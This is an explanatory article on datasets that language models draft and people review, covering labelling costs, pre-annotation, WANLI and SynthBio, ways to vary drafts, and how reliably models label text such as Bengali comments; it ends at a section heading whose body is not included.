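# Training data drafted by language models and checked by people: quality, annotator bias and cultural skew

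## What it means for a model to draft data and people to check it

Model-drafted, human-checked data is produced by a language model, then reviewed by people, and is used to train or test machine-learning systems. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Dataset builders use it both to write text, such as a restaurant review or an exam question, and to answer questions about text, such as whether a message is an insult.

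A dataset consists of examples, or items, such as messages, questions with their answers, or pairs of sentences. A label is the category or value that someone assigns to an example, and annotation is the work of assigning labels. A model that trains on labelled examples learns to predict the labels of new ones, and its developers usually test it on labelled examples that they held back. In fine-tuning, developers take a language model that has already had general training on unlabelled text and train it further on a much smaller dataset chosen for one purpose.

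A hypothetical discussion site wants to fine-tune a model to flag offensive messages. It needs 10,000 short messages, each labelled "offensive" or "not offensive". The work needed to build this dataset is typical, and most of it is dull.

### The cost of doing it by hand

People have to find or write the messages, then read and label every one. Annotators make mistakes and disagree about what is offensive, so careful projects collect several labels per item. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to split labelling between people and ChatGPT, assumes five annotators per item at $15 an hour where a dataset's makers had not published a price for human labels. On those assumptions, and at ten seconds a label, the 50,000 labels for the 10,000 messages would take about 139 hours and cost about $2,100.

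*SynthBio* (Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2021) points out that datasets people write from scratch tend to consist of short texts, because writing takes longer than labelling. Researchers often collect text from the web instead, which brings in noise and bias.

Expert judgement costs the most. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), twelve researchers recorded how 41 research papers on language technology describe their human annotators. They filled in 26 categories for each annotation task they found and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their time cost about €6,300, or roughly €150 a paper.

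### Who does what

There are several ways to divide the work between model and people, and they leave the people with different powers.

| Division of labour | With the 10,000 messages | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes, people label | The model invents messages and people decide which are offensive | Choose a label, or discard a message that makes no sense |
| Model labels, people review | The messages are real; the model proposes a label for each | Approve the label or change it |
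| Model writes and labels, people approve | The model receives a request for 5,000 offensive and 5,000 harmless messages | Approve the pair, edit the text or the label, or discard both |
| People write and label, model checks | The model flags labels that differ from its own answer | Keep the original label or change it |

When developers ask a language model to write an example of a given type, that type becomes the example's label. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) describes a system that finds mentions of datasets in research papers. Labelled examples were scarce, so the system's developers gave a GPT model some hand-annotated mentions as patterns for new ones, and specified the type of mention (named, descriptive or vague) and the subject area. A label obtained this way records what the developers requested, so a reviewer mainly has to judge whether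 the text matches the request.

Reviewing proposed labels is a narrower job. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of language-technology research on Africa, used two models to sort papers into relevant and irrelevant. People then read 2,281 titles and abstracts, including some that only one of the models had picked, and confirmed 1,902, rejecting about one in six.

People can check a model by testing it on a sample, without checking each item it later labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues labelled 41 papers by hand, then ran six models on the same papers and compared the answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.606 against the agreed human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The human annotators had scored 0.585 against each other. Based on that test, the researchers used the model to label another 1,603 papers for €8,300, about €5 each.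 They therefore treat the results as evidence about overall patterns, not as judgements of single papers.

The reverse arrangement, in which people work first and a model checks, can reveal errors that human checkers missed. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had experts label papers on datasets and had a second expert correct the labels. When they rechecked 100 of these labels with the help of a model's answers, 26% were still wrong, often because the experts had missed a fine detail. The model's answers guided the recheck, so the figure is not an independent measure of error, but it is a reason not to assume that labels are correct because a person checked them.

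Some projects don't fit neatly into any of these patterns. In *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) wanted conversations between experienced teaching coaches and new instructors, but privacy concerns had limited them to four recorded sessions in two months. They used a model to write the novice's lines and had 18 human experts write the replies, which produced 123 dialogues. Because that was too few for fine-tuning, they used a second model to generate more in the same style. After filtering for format, the full set contained 1,415 dialogues. Experts had therefore taken part in fewer than one in ten of the dialogues used to train the final model.

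### From taggers to ChatGPT

People were correcting machine output long before language models could write passable text. An older name for the practice is pre-annotation, in which a program proposes a label and a person accepts or changes it. The Penn Treebank project, which added grammatical markings to a large collection of English text, used pre-annotation in the early 1990s to label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. According to the project's own figures, tagging from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's tags, with twice as much disagreement between annotators and an error rate about 50% higher.

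A program can save annotators time even if it makes many mistakes. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) trained eight versions of a part-of-speech tagger on 10 to 37,990 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and had two annotators correct the output. With the best version, the time for ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5 for one annotator and from 11.5 to 2.5 for the other. The annotators did the manual tagging after the assisted tagging, so practice does not explain the gain. A version trained on just 50 sentences, which tagged 81.6% of words correctly, saved about as much time as the best. Only the worst version made annotators significantly slower.

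The effect on quality was mixed. The weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best tagger's suggestions, while the stronger annotator's fell from 98.1% to 95.8% when correcting a tagger that was 81.6% accurate. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from two people annotating 25 sentences at a time, all of which they had annotated before. The change in the type of error is more informative. The stronger annotator made scattered mistakes when working by hand, but repeated the tagger's frequent error of marking past participles as adjectives when given the best tagger's suggestions. This is an early example of anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences a later judgement.

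Pre-annotation did not always save time. In the earlier studies Fort and Sagot reviewed, perfect suggestions cut the time for extracting protein interactions from papers by more than a third, but a careful experiment on marking the meaning of sentences found no direct time saving.

A tagger can only label existing text, but once language models could write fluently, they could supply the text too. The first datasets of this kind appeared in 2021 and 2022. They included SynthBio, a set of fictional biographies that people edited, and WANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people revised and labelled. Researchers were also trying the same models as labellers. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) credits an early study with showing that labels from GPT-3 could train other models as well as human labels did, at a fraction of the cost.

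*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made the idea famous. It used 6,183 tweets and news articles, which trained political science students had labelled, for tasks such as identifying a text's topic, its stance and whether it concerned content moderation. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, got the same written instructions. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each of its labels cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the crowdworkers' price. At those prices, labelling each of the 10,000 messages once would cost about $30 instead of $900.

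The claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the trained students, and only on texts that two of them had labeled the same way. No model can score higher than the students on such a test, and it leaves out the texts they disagreed on, which were presumably the hard ones. Gilardi and colleagues also reported that two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for the students and 56% for the crowdworkers. But a model that made the same mistakes in both runs would score 100% on this measure. On the simplest task, labeling texts as relevant or not, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%.

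Later work has mostly examined where the result holds. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?* that chatbots sometimes are. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on the automatic scoring of student answers, cites a study in which GPT-4 beat both trained annotators and crowdworkers, but still concludes that people need to validate a model's labels. However, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 social-science papers on the subject and found that many recommend labelling by model without rigorous validation, while only eight argue against it.

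### How common it is now

By 2026, model-generated data is common. Winata and colleagues sampled up to 100 dataset papers a year from each of several large AI conferences, and the share that introduced model-generated data rose at every conference between 2022 and 2024. A model classified the papers and sometimes mistook human annotation for machine output, so the upward trend is more certain than the exact shares. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, screened papers from three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that research at all three routinely used synthetic data in both years. Neither team counted human-checked data separately.

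Labour figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Cost Does Not Buy Impact*, an audit of 173,000 datasets, estimates that the median working hours behind human-made datasets fell 15% between 2022 and 2025, while the hours rose for every other kind of dataset. The audit treats this as a possible sign that models are replacing labour.

Data described as human-made may now include text written by models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid crowdworkers to write free text. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. There is no reliable way to detect such text, so some of those suspicions may be wrong and other cases must have gone unnoticed. A dataset builder who tries to avoid model drafts may be getting them anyway, and because they are unlabelled, reviewers won't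 know to check them more carefully.

### Faults in an item and faults in the collection

Suppose the model writes all 10,000 messages, and one of them is a plain insult labelled "not offensive". This is an item fault, because the label is wrong regardless of the other 9,999 messages. A reviewer can correct it with one click.

Now suppose that 7,000 of the messages mention American towns, schools or sports, though most of the site's users live in India and Nigeria. Each message may be natural and correctly labelled, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would be right to approve them. The skew shows up only when someone counts across the whole collection. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, treats both accurate labels and coverage that reflects the cases the model will meet in use as parts of data quality. Datasets that no model drafted can be skewed too. In WikiBio, a dataset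 of biographies taken from Wikipedia, Yuan and colleagues found that about 60% of the texts in the test portion use mostly "he" and 12% mostly "she".

Checking items one at a time can create a fault in the dataset as a whole. Suppose the model drafts 5,000 messages set in the United States and 5,000 set in India. Reviewers discard 10% of the American messages and 40% of the Indian ones, because the model writes Indian English badly or because the reviewers don't know it well. The finished set has 4,500 American messages and 3,000 Indian ones, so the even split has become 60 to 40, even if every discard was defensible.

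Item faults can also be concentrated in one part of a dataset. Most of the disagreements in *The Rise of AfricaNLP* concerned papers in Arabic, from countries such as Morocco and Egypt, so a careless check would have harmed the survey's coverage of North Africa more than its coverage of other regions. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 labels in the invented dataset are wrong, which makes it 97% correct overall, and that 500 of the messages are in Nigerian English. If the errors are spread evenly, about 15 of those 500 labels are wrong. If half of the errors fall among those messages, 150 are wrong, and the model learns from labels that are wrong 30% of the time for one group of users and less than 2% of the time for everyone else.

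## Having the model write examples

The discussion site could ask a model for 5,000 offensive messages and 5,000 harmless ones. The drafts would probably resemble one another, and some would not match the label in the request. Much of the research on drafting tries to make the drafts more varied without producing more that don't match their labels.

### How GPT-3 drafted WANLI

Crowdworkers who have to write thousands of examples also repeat themselves, falling back on a few quick strategies, and a model that learns those strategies fails where they no longer apply. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) therefore had GPT-3 write the examples and people judge them. Their task was natural language inference. Each example pairs one sentence, the premise, with another, the hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction)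 or does neither (neutral).

They began with MultiNLI, an existing dataset of 393,000 such pairs. To find pairs worth imitating, they trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa-large, on MultiNLI for five passes, or epochs, and tracked the probability it gave to each pair's correct label. The probability hardly changed between epochs for most pairs, but it kept changing substantially for some, which they call ambiguous. Earlier research had found that training on ambiguous pairs makes a model more robust. They used the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs under each label, 98,176 in total, as seeds.

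One seed is not enough to convey a pattern, so Liu and colleagues grouped each seed with the four most similar pairs that had the same label. They measured similarity by comparing the long lists of numbers that RoBERTa computes from each pair on the way to its answer. Because RoBERTa had trained on this task, pairs with similar numbers tended to need similar reasoning, whatever their topics. One seed has the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect". The pairs grouped with it include one about six American states and the other 44, and one about a resort that is quiet in spring, autumn and winter and therefore crowded in summer. All of these pairs require subtracting a part from a whole.

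GPT-3 Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, then received the five pairs, with the seed last, and an instruction to write another pair with the same relationship. It produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". This pair applies the same reasoning to a new topic, and nobody had to notice or describe the pattern.

GPT-3 wrote five drafts for each seed, and most of them never reached the finished dataset.

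| Stage | Pairs left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 372,404 | Five drafts per seed, minus the badly formatted ones |
| Simple filters | 287,241 | Most of the rejected drafts had a hypothesis identical to the premise |
| Variability filter | 143,619 | The less ambiguous half went |
| Human review | 118,724 | Two workers read each pair; the rest never went to review |
| Finished dataset | 107,885 | Workers had discarded about 9% |

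The variability filter needs some explanation. Liu and colleagues could not measure a draft's ambiguity as they had measured a seed's, because a draft has no correct label yet and RoBERTa had not trained on it. They instead ran each draft through the five versions of RoBERTa that they had saved, one from the end of each epoch, and computed what they call the estimated max variability:

σ(x) = max over labels y of SD{ p₁(y|x), p₂(y|x), …, p₅(y|x) }

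Here x is the draft, p₁(y|x) is the probability that the first saved version gives to label y, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the five versions put the probability of entailment at 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.26. If they put it at 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, the standard deviation is about 0.01. The draft's score is the largest of the standard deviations for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The half of the drafts with the highest scores were kept, in equal numbers for each intended label.

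This estimate is a rough substitute for ordinary variability. The two had a correlation of only 0.53 on MultiNLI pairs that Liu and colleagues held out of training. A garbled draft can also produce unstable predictions and so pass the filter, which is one reason to have people read the drafts it keeps.

### What the reviewers did, and what they cost

The 62 crowdworkers labeled each pair without seeing a proposed label. They could also edit the text or discard the pair. Two workers reviewed each pair, and Liu and colleagues dropped it if either worker discarded it. If both workers left the text unchanged but chose different labels, the team picked one of the two labels at random.

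GPT-3's drafts cost $677.89. Workers earned $0.12 per review, so reviewing 118,724 pairs twice would cost about $28,500, or 42 times as much as the drafts. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per review. A cheaper model would have saved less than $678. Reviewing the half of the drafts that the variability filter removed would have added about $34,500.

At WANLI's rates, 10,000 finished messages would cost the discussion site about $63 for drafting and $2,640 for review. The total is more than the $2,100 estimated earlier for five plain labels on each message, mainly because WANLI's workers earned more per hour and took longer over each item. Drafting with a model saves the cost of writing or collecting the texts, but not the cost of judging them.

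Liu and colleagues restricted editing because workers in their pilots who could edit freely often simplified the pairs and reintroduced artefacts, which are clues that give away the label without any reasoning. For example, crowdworkers who have to invent a contradiction often use "nobody" or "not", and a model can learn to spot the word and ignore the premise. Workers paid by the item are tempted to take the same shortcuts when they rewrite a pair.

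The instructions asked for minimal changes, and a revision was kept only if both workers had revised the pair. Revised pairs make up 3.54% of the finished dataset, or around 3,800 pairs. Most changes were small, such as fixing an unclear pronoun or a mismatched tense. The figure is low partly because both workers had to revise a pair for it to count, so it overstates how good the drafts were.

The labels needed much more correction than the text. Liu and colleagues had balanced the seeds and the filtered drafts across the three labels, so a third of the drafts should have been contradictions, but reviewers gave that label to only 15% of the finished pairs. Contradictions were probably hard for GPT-3 to copy because it was trained on mostly coherent text, where a sentence seldom contradicts the one before it. If reviewers discarded pairs evenly across the labels, more than half of the intended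 contradictions were something else, and a model trained on the intended labels would have been trained on those errors.

### What training on WANLI gained and lost

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and another on WANLI, a dataset about a quarter of the size. The WANLI model did better on all eight test sets they used, none of which came from either dataset. On HANS, which is designed to detect reliance on words shared between premise and hypothesis, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 78% for the MultiNLI model. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool existing models, its accuracy was 41%, compared with 32%.

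On MultiNLI's development set, however, accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the WANLI model had not learned MultiNLI's artefacts. A simple classifier that reads only the hypothesis should score about 33% on balanced data, but it scored 49.6% on MultiNLI and 41.6% on WANLI. The ten-point loss would still matter to a developer whose users write text like MultiNLI's. Training on both datasets almost removed the loss, raising MultiNLI accuracy to 89.9%, but lowered accuracy on HANS to 82%.

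Choosing difficult pairs does not fully explain the gains. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on an equally large set of MultiNLI's own most ambiguous pairs, it scored 75% on HANS and 33% on Adversarial NLI. The new drafts and labels must also have contributed, but it is hard to tell how much each stage did. Testing the neighbours, the filter and the review separately would have meant building the dataset several times, which the team could not afford.

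### Editing whole texts

People had a much bigger job in making SynthBio, the set of fictional biographies from 2021. Yuan and colleagues used a template to fix each fictional person's gender, nationality and birth date, and a model with 137 billion parameters to supply the remaining facts, such as parents and cause of death. People corrected each list of facts. A related model then wrote three biographies from each corrected list, and people edited those, deleting anything the list did not support and adding anything the draft had left out.

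Reviewers discarded 2% of the lists and edited 44%, but they discarded 43% of the biographies and edited nearly all of the rest. The finished biographies averaged 112 words, compared with 234 for the raw drafts. Reviewers spent an average of 239 seconds on each draft biography. Including the time spent on discarded drafts, each finished biography took about seven minutes, compared with well under a minute for a finished WANLI pair.

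Length explains part of the difference. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, a pair of sentences has none about 90% of the time, and a ten-sentence biography only about 60%. A biography can also be repaired in many ways, whereas a pair mostly needs one choice among three labels. The work did produce more accurate biographies. Human raters scored SynthBio's at 3.75 out of 4 for faithfulness to their lists, against 2.5 for WikiBio's. For short messages like the discussion site's, WANLI is the better guide to how much work to expect.

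### Varied drafts get more labels wrong

WANLI got its variety from thousands of different seeds. A team without a starting dataset can instead get variety by making the model's choice of words less predictable. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, measured the drawbacks of doing this. They asked a version of GPT-3 for texts with given labels in eight classification tasks, such as positive and negative film reviews, and trained a small classifier on each set of at least about 5,600 drafts.

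A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token, a word or piece of a word, according to a set of probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, the rarer one has a 16% chance at T = 1.3 and less than 0.1% at T = 0.3. Logit suppression more directly lowers the probability of the tokens that are most common in the drafts so far, here the top 100.

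Chung and colleagues then tried two fixes. Label replacement changes a draft's label to fit what the model wrote, and out-of-scope filtering removes drafts that fit none of the labels or fall outside the task.

| Method | Variety of the drafts | Share of correct labels | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit suppression | Higher | Clearly lower | Higher when used alone |
| High temperature | Higher | Somewhat lower | Higher when used alone |
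| Label replacement, after both | Unchanged | Higher | 14.4 points higher |
| Out-of-scope filtering | Same or lower | Same or higher | No consistent change |

A model that avoids the words it uses most often will eventually avoid the words that make a review positive, and the review will no longer match its label. That is why the two diversifying methods together improved the classifier little more than high temperature alone. Together they raised its accuracy over the most predictable drafts by 9.4 points when the wrong labels were kept and by 17.8 points when those labels were replaced. Correcting labels therefore helps more when the drafts are varied.

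The 14.4 points are best read as an upper limit, because Chung and colleagues replaced labels using the most accurate classifier available for each task in place of a human reviewer, and real reviewers tire and disagree. In a version that needed less reviewing, they corrected just 180 labels per dataset and used small classifiers to extend the corrections to the rest. This was enough for the final classifier to beat GPT-3 at the same task.

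In most tasks fewer than 4% of drafts were out of scope, so there was little to filter out, although the figure was 21% for tweets labelled by emotion. Chung and colleagues suspect that the filter also removed useful borderline cases.

### Stronger models, better labels, more repetition

GPT-4 largely avoided the problem with contradictions that GPT-3, a weaker writer, had in WANLI. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave several models the instructions crowdworkers had received for SNLI, an older inference dataset. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, including all 100 of its contradictions, compared with 93% of the crowdworkers' labels.

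The artefacts got worse, though. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 72% on the crowdworkers' pairs and between 86% and 96% on pairs from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. In GPT-4's training set, which had roughly 44,500 contradictions, the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times. It correctly contradicts "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", so the problem is its frequency across the set. A model trained on this data can learn to treat any mention of swimming as a sign of contradiction.

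The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage. SNLI's crowdworkers were advised not to reuse sentences, while GPT-4 handled each premise separately, with no record of its earlier answers. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt and did no filtering, though a team in a hurry would do the same.

The same weakness affects the discussion site's kind of data. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found that models writing toxic text reused a narrow range of insults, and that detoxification systems trained on that text did worse than those trained on human text.

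The labels are also unreliable in some cases. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote 1,157 pairs from mathematical sentences, and when it later labelled its own neutral pairs, it called 41% of them entailments. Some of these were errors in the later labelling rather than the writing, since GPT-4 also mislabelled about 31% of the neutral pairs in a separate test set. Either way, a person needs to decide the label when the model's two labels differ.

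### Getting different ideas out of a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to the later training that turns a language model into an assistant as a reason better models repeat themselves more. In that training, people rate the model's answers and tend to prefer familiar text, so the model shifts towards the most typical answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models and found that they converged on the same answers. Even when prompts asked for something unusual, the models mostly gave the same unusual answer. Where Anthropic's Fable 5 did depart from the common choice, it said "gouda" in all eight runs. Most of the variety was between models, so drafting with several of them should add a little variety.

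Raising the temperature does not solve this. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that temperature varies the wording but not the concepts. At high temperature, the site might get forty wordings of the same insult about a football team. The paper also notes that variety declines over hundreds of separate batches.

One remedy is to let the model see its other drafts. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues describe two ways to do this in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*. The prompt can ask for many candidates in a single reply, or for one at a time while showing the model those it has already written. Zhang and colleagues also ask for a probability with each candidate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and the program then draws from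 that list. Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions. These covered 93% of the possible answers when the prompt only asked for many answers, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the two prompts gave about equal coverage.

Another approach is to choose the idea before the wording. *Intent Factored Generation* first draws a few keywords or a summary at high temperature, then writes the text at a lower temperature. This varies what the drafts are about while keeping the sentences coherent. Developers can also choose the ideas themselves. For their coaching dialogues, Chen and colleagues gave each simulated novice a random subject, course level and personality, plus one of 40 teaching problems that an expert had listed. The experts who wrote the human half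 of the dialogues wrote about 87 more words to extroverted novices. Raters still found the novices' problems too direct, with too little context. For classification data, *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that drafts written from assigned attributes were still less varied than real texts.

Real text seems to be the most dependable source of variety. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) had a model rewrite real messages to remove toxic content, and the result was slightly more varied than the original. Conversations that a model wrote from scratch formed dense clusters of near-repeats. If its privacy rules allow, the discussion site would do better to have a model disguise or alter real messages than to have it invent 10,000 new ones.

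It is less clear that WANLI's search for ambiguous items still helps. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had open models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 write data for several language tasks. Showing the models ambiguous examples, or asking for ambiguous items outright, had no consistent effect on how ambiguous the drafts were. Near-duplicates were so common that the team often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much data as it kept. Selecting drafts by difficulty also worked differently than on human data. Training on the difficult third generally produced weaker models, while training on the third that a classifier most often labelled as intended worked better.

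That does not refute WANLI, because no person relabelled these drafts, and a wrong label can make a draft look difficult. The models were also small, at 4 to 27 billion parameters, and their prompts contained a few fixed examples instead of thousands of groups that each share a pattern.

### What reviewers change now

In recent pipelines, programs and other models reject many of the bad drafts before people review the rest. *Delulu* (2026), a set of code completions with deliberate errors, ran every draft to confirm that it failed in the intended way. Experts then accepted 1,744 of the 1,957 surviving drafts unchanged, edited 207 and removed 6. For *AgentCollabBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents work together, people wrote 39 tasks to set the standard and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the rest. After automatic checks, two reviewers had to accept each task independently, and about 10% needed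 correction first.

Some of the apparent improvement from SynthBio's 43% discard rate to these numbers is real, but the comparison exaggerates it, because SynthBio's reviewers saw every biography, while *Delulu*'s saw only code that had already passed a test. Farsi conversations can't be tested automatically in this way. Native speakers revised 63% of the Farsi dialogues that GPT-4o wrote for *TalkFa* (2026), but only 17% of those it translated from existing dialogues, which again supports starting from human text.

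Factual questions need a lot of repair too. *DisastQA* (2026), which presents a test on disaster management, reports factual errors in 15% to 20% of the drafts. In about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions, the wrong options were too weak to test anything. Experts rewrote between 80% and 100% of the longer model answers.

Automatic screening is weakest in languages with the fewest reviewers. *InstructLR* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft 50,000 instructions in Zarma, a West African language. An older Gemini model then checked them with the help of 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and some glossaries. It flagged 9% as top priority, corrected 5% itself and passed the remaining 86%. With so little Zarma to go on, the checker could easily miss errors the drafting model makes.

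Screening can also flag items that have nothing wrong with them. In *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a set of questions about information-rich images, screening flagged 82% of 8,960 items. After two annotators made corrections and dismissed false alarms, all 8,960 went into the dataset. A final acceptance rate of 100% doesn't measure how many items are correct, because the annotators may have repaired everything or may have been lenient.

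Some teams no longer have people read every item. For *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026), the researchers sampled 100 candidate tasks from each of three automatic checks, judged the tasks themselves, and agreed with the program in 93% to 100% of cases. Every disagreement was over a task that the program had rejected and the researchers would have kept. This is reassuring about the accepted tasks, but the samples were small. When people find no errors in 98 accepted tasks, as in the first sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

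## Having the model propose labels, and choosing which ones people check

If the discussion site uses real messages, the model only has to label them. The site's operators then have to decide what instructions to give the model and which of its labels people will check.

### From a codebook to a label

A codebook defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases. Human annotators have long worked from codebooks, and a model can receive the same text. The site's codebook might define an offensive message as one that insults a person or group, and add that harsh criticism of an idea doesn't count. The prompt contains the codebook, the permitted labels and a message, and asks for one of those labels. A program then checks that the answer is a permitted label, because models sometimes return something else. When gpt-3.5-turbo wouldn't choose a label in the CoAnnotating study, Li and colleagues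 recorded its answer as an extra label and treated it as a sign of uncertainty.

*MEGAnno+* (Kim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that runs the labelling and lets people verify the results. *CALICO* (2026) focuses instead on the prompts made from a codebook, which experts can inspect, refine and save as numbered versions. A small change in wording can change the labels, so if the site rewrites a rule after 4,000 messages, it needs to know which labels came from the old rule.

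Li and colleagues tested seven wordings of each question, including a plain instruction, a paraphrase of it, a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a leading question that began "I think" and ended "Do you agree?" Repeating a single wording usually produced the same answer, while changing the wording exposed many more doubtful items. A label that stays the same over ten repetitions of one prompt may therefore still depend on the prompt's wording.

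*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier findings that models favour options near the start of a list and distinguish categories less well as the list grows. The site has only two labels, so it can easily ask the model about each message twice, once in each order, and treat a changed answer as doubtful.

Detailed rules usually help, but not always. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, tested four models on short sentences written for Duolingo, a language-learning app. The models had to decide what each sentence revealed about its speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent or ate meat. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of items given a label that should have it) and recall (the share of items that should have the label that receive it). If 1,000 messages are offensive and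 a model flags 600, of which 540 are offensive, its precision is 90%, its recall is 54% and its F1 is 2 × 0.90 × 0.54 / (0.90 + 0.54), or about 68%.

With only a short definition and one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24% at identifying meat-eaters. It scored 83% when the prompt added rules for difficult cases and told it to look first for a food and then check whether that food contained meat. But the detailed rules lowered DeepSeek V3's score for vegetarians from 70% to 59%. On one label, 76% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations with the short prompt discussed the example in the prompt instead of the sentence it was supposed to label. Reading a few dozen explanations before the full run would reveal a fault like that.

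### Where model labels hold up

The strong results that Gilardi and colleagues reported for ChatGPT don't carry over to every task. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 social media comments, mostly in Bengali, by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They compared the models with human annotators on 500 of the comments. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the comments that people had marked as hateful and 75% of those marked as sarcastic.

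| Number of the 500 comments labelled | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| "Other" as the topic | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |

Overall accuracy would hide most of this failure. If 920 of the site's 10,000 messages were offensive, the same share as in the Bengali sample, a model that missed 80% of them and made no other mistakes would still label about 93% of the messages correctly. Agreement between models can be misleading in the same way. The four models nearly always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but all four never labeled the same comment sarcastic. Their Fleiss' kappa, a kappa score for more than two annotators, was −0.001 for sarcasm, which is no better than chance.

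Pramanik and colleagues blame this "label collapse" on the codebook's rule that annotators should choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when a comment was unclear. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test a codebook without that rule, and the human annotators had the same rule. Claude also chose "Other" much less often than people did. The models may have been worse at Bengali, and the prompt had them fill in a whole file of comments, which could have made their labelling less careful. The prompt also included advice to favour neutral labels where appropriate, which the site would do well to leave out. The site could also offer "unsure" as an option and send those messages to people.

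Human labels can also have low recall. Gao and colleagues started with about 195,000 short texts that language experts had labelled as part of their routine work. They wrote more detailed rules with help from GPT-4o, then had annotators relabel a few thousand of the texts without seeing the model's answers. Measured against the new labels, the experts' labels were usually correct (precision was above 90% for eight of the nine attributes) but often missing (recall was often around 50%). The model caught some of these omissions, including one for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which implies that the speaker is a vegetarian.

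The 50% probably overstates how much the experts missed. Gao and colleagues chose about twice as many texts where the model's label differed from the original as texts where the two matched, so the sample contained unusually many errors. Some of the original labels also became wrong only because the rules had changed. The method is still a good way to find mistakes in an existing dataset, since a reviewer sees far more of them than in a random sample.

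On the relabelled texts, the best model for each attribute scored between 83% and 93% on seven of the nine attributes. The exceptions were whether the speaker was a child, at 44%, and whether the sentence was serious, at 66%. The models tended to react to single words, such as marking a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mom. Duolingo nevertheless put prompts based on these rules into production, and labelling that had taken annotators about two weeks now takes about three hours, though the faster labelling is less useful for attributes that the models identify poorly.

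### Errors that a better prompt won't fix

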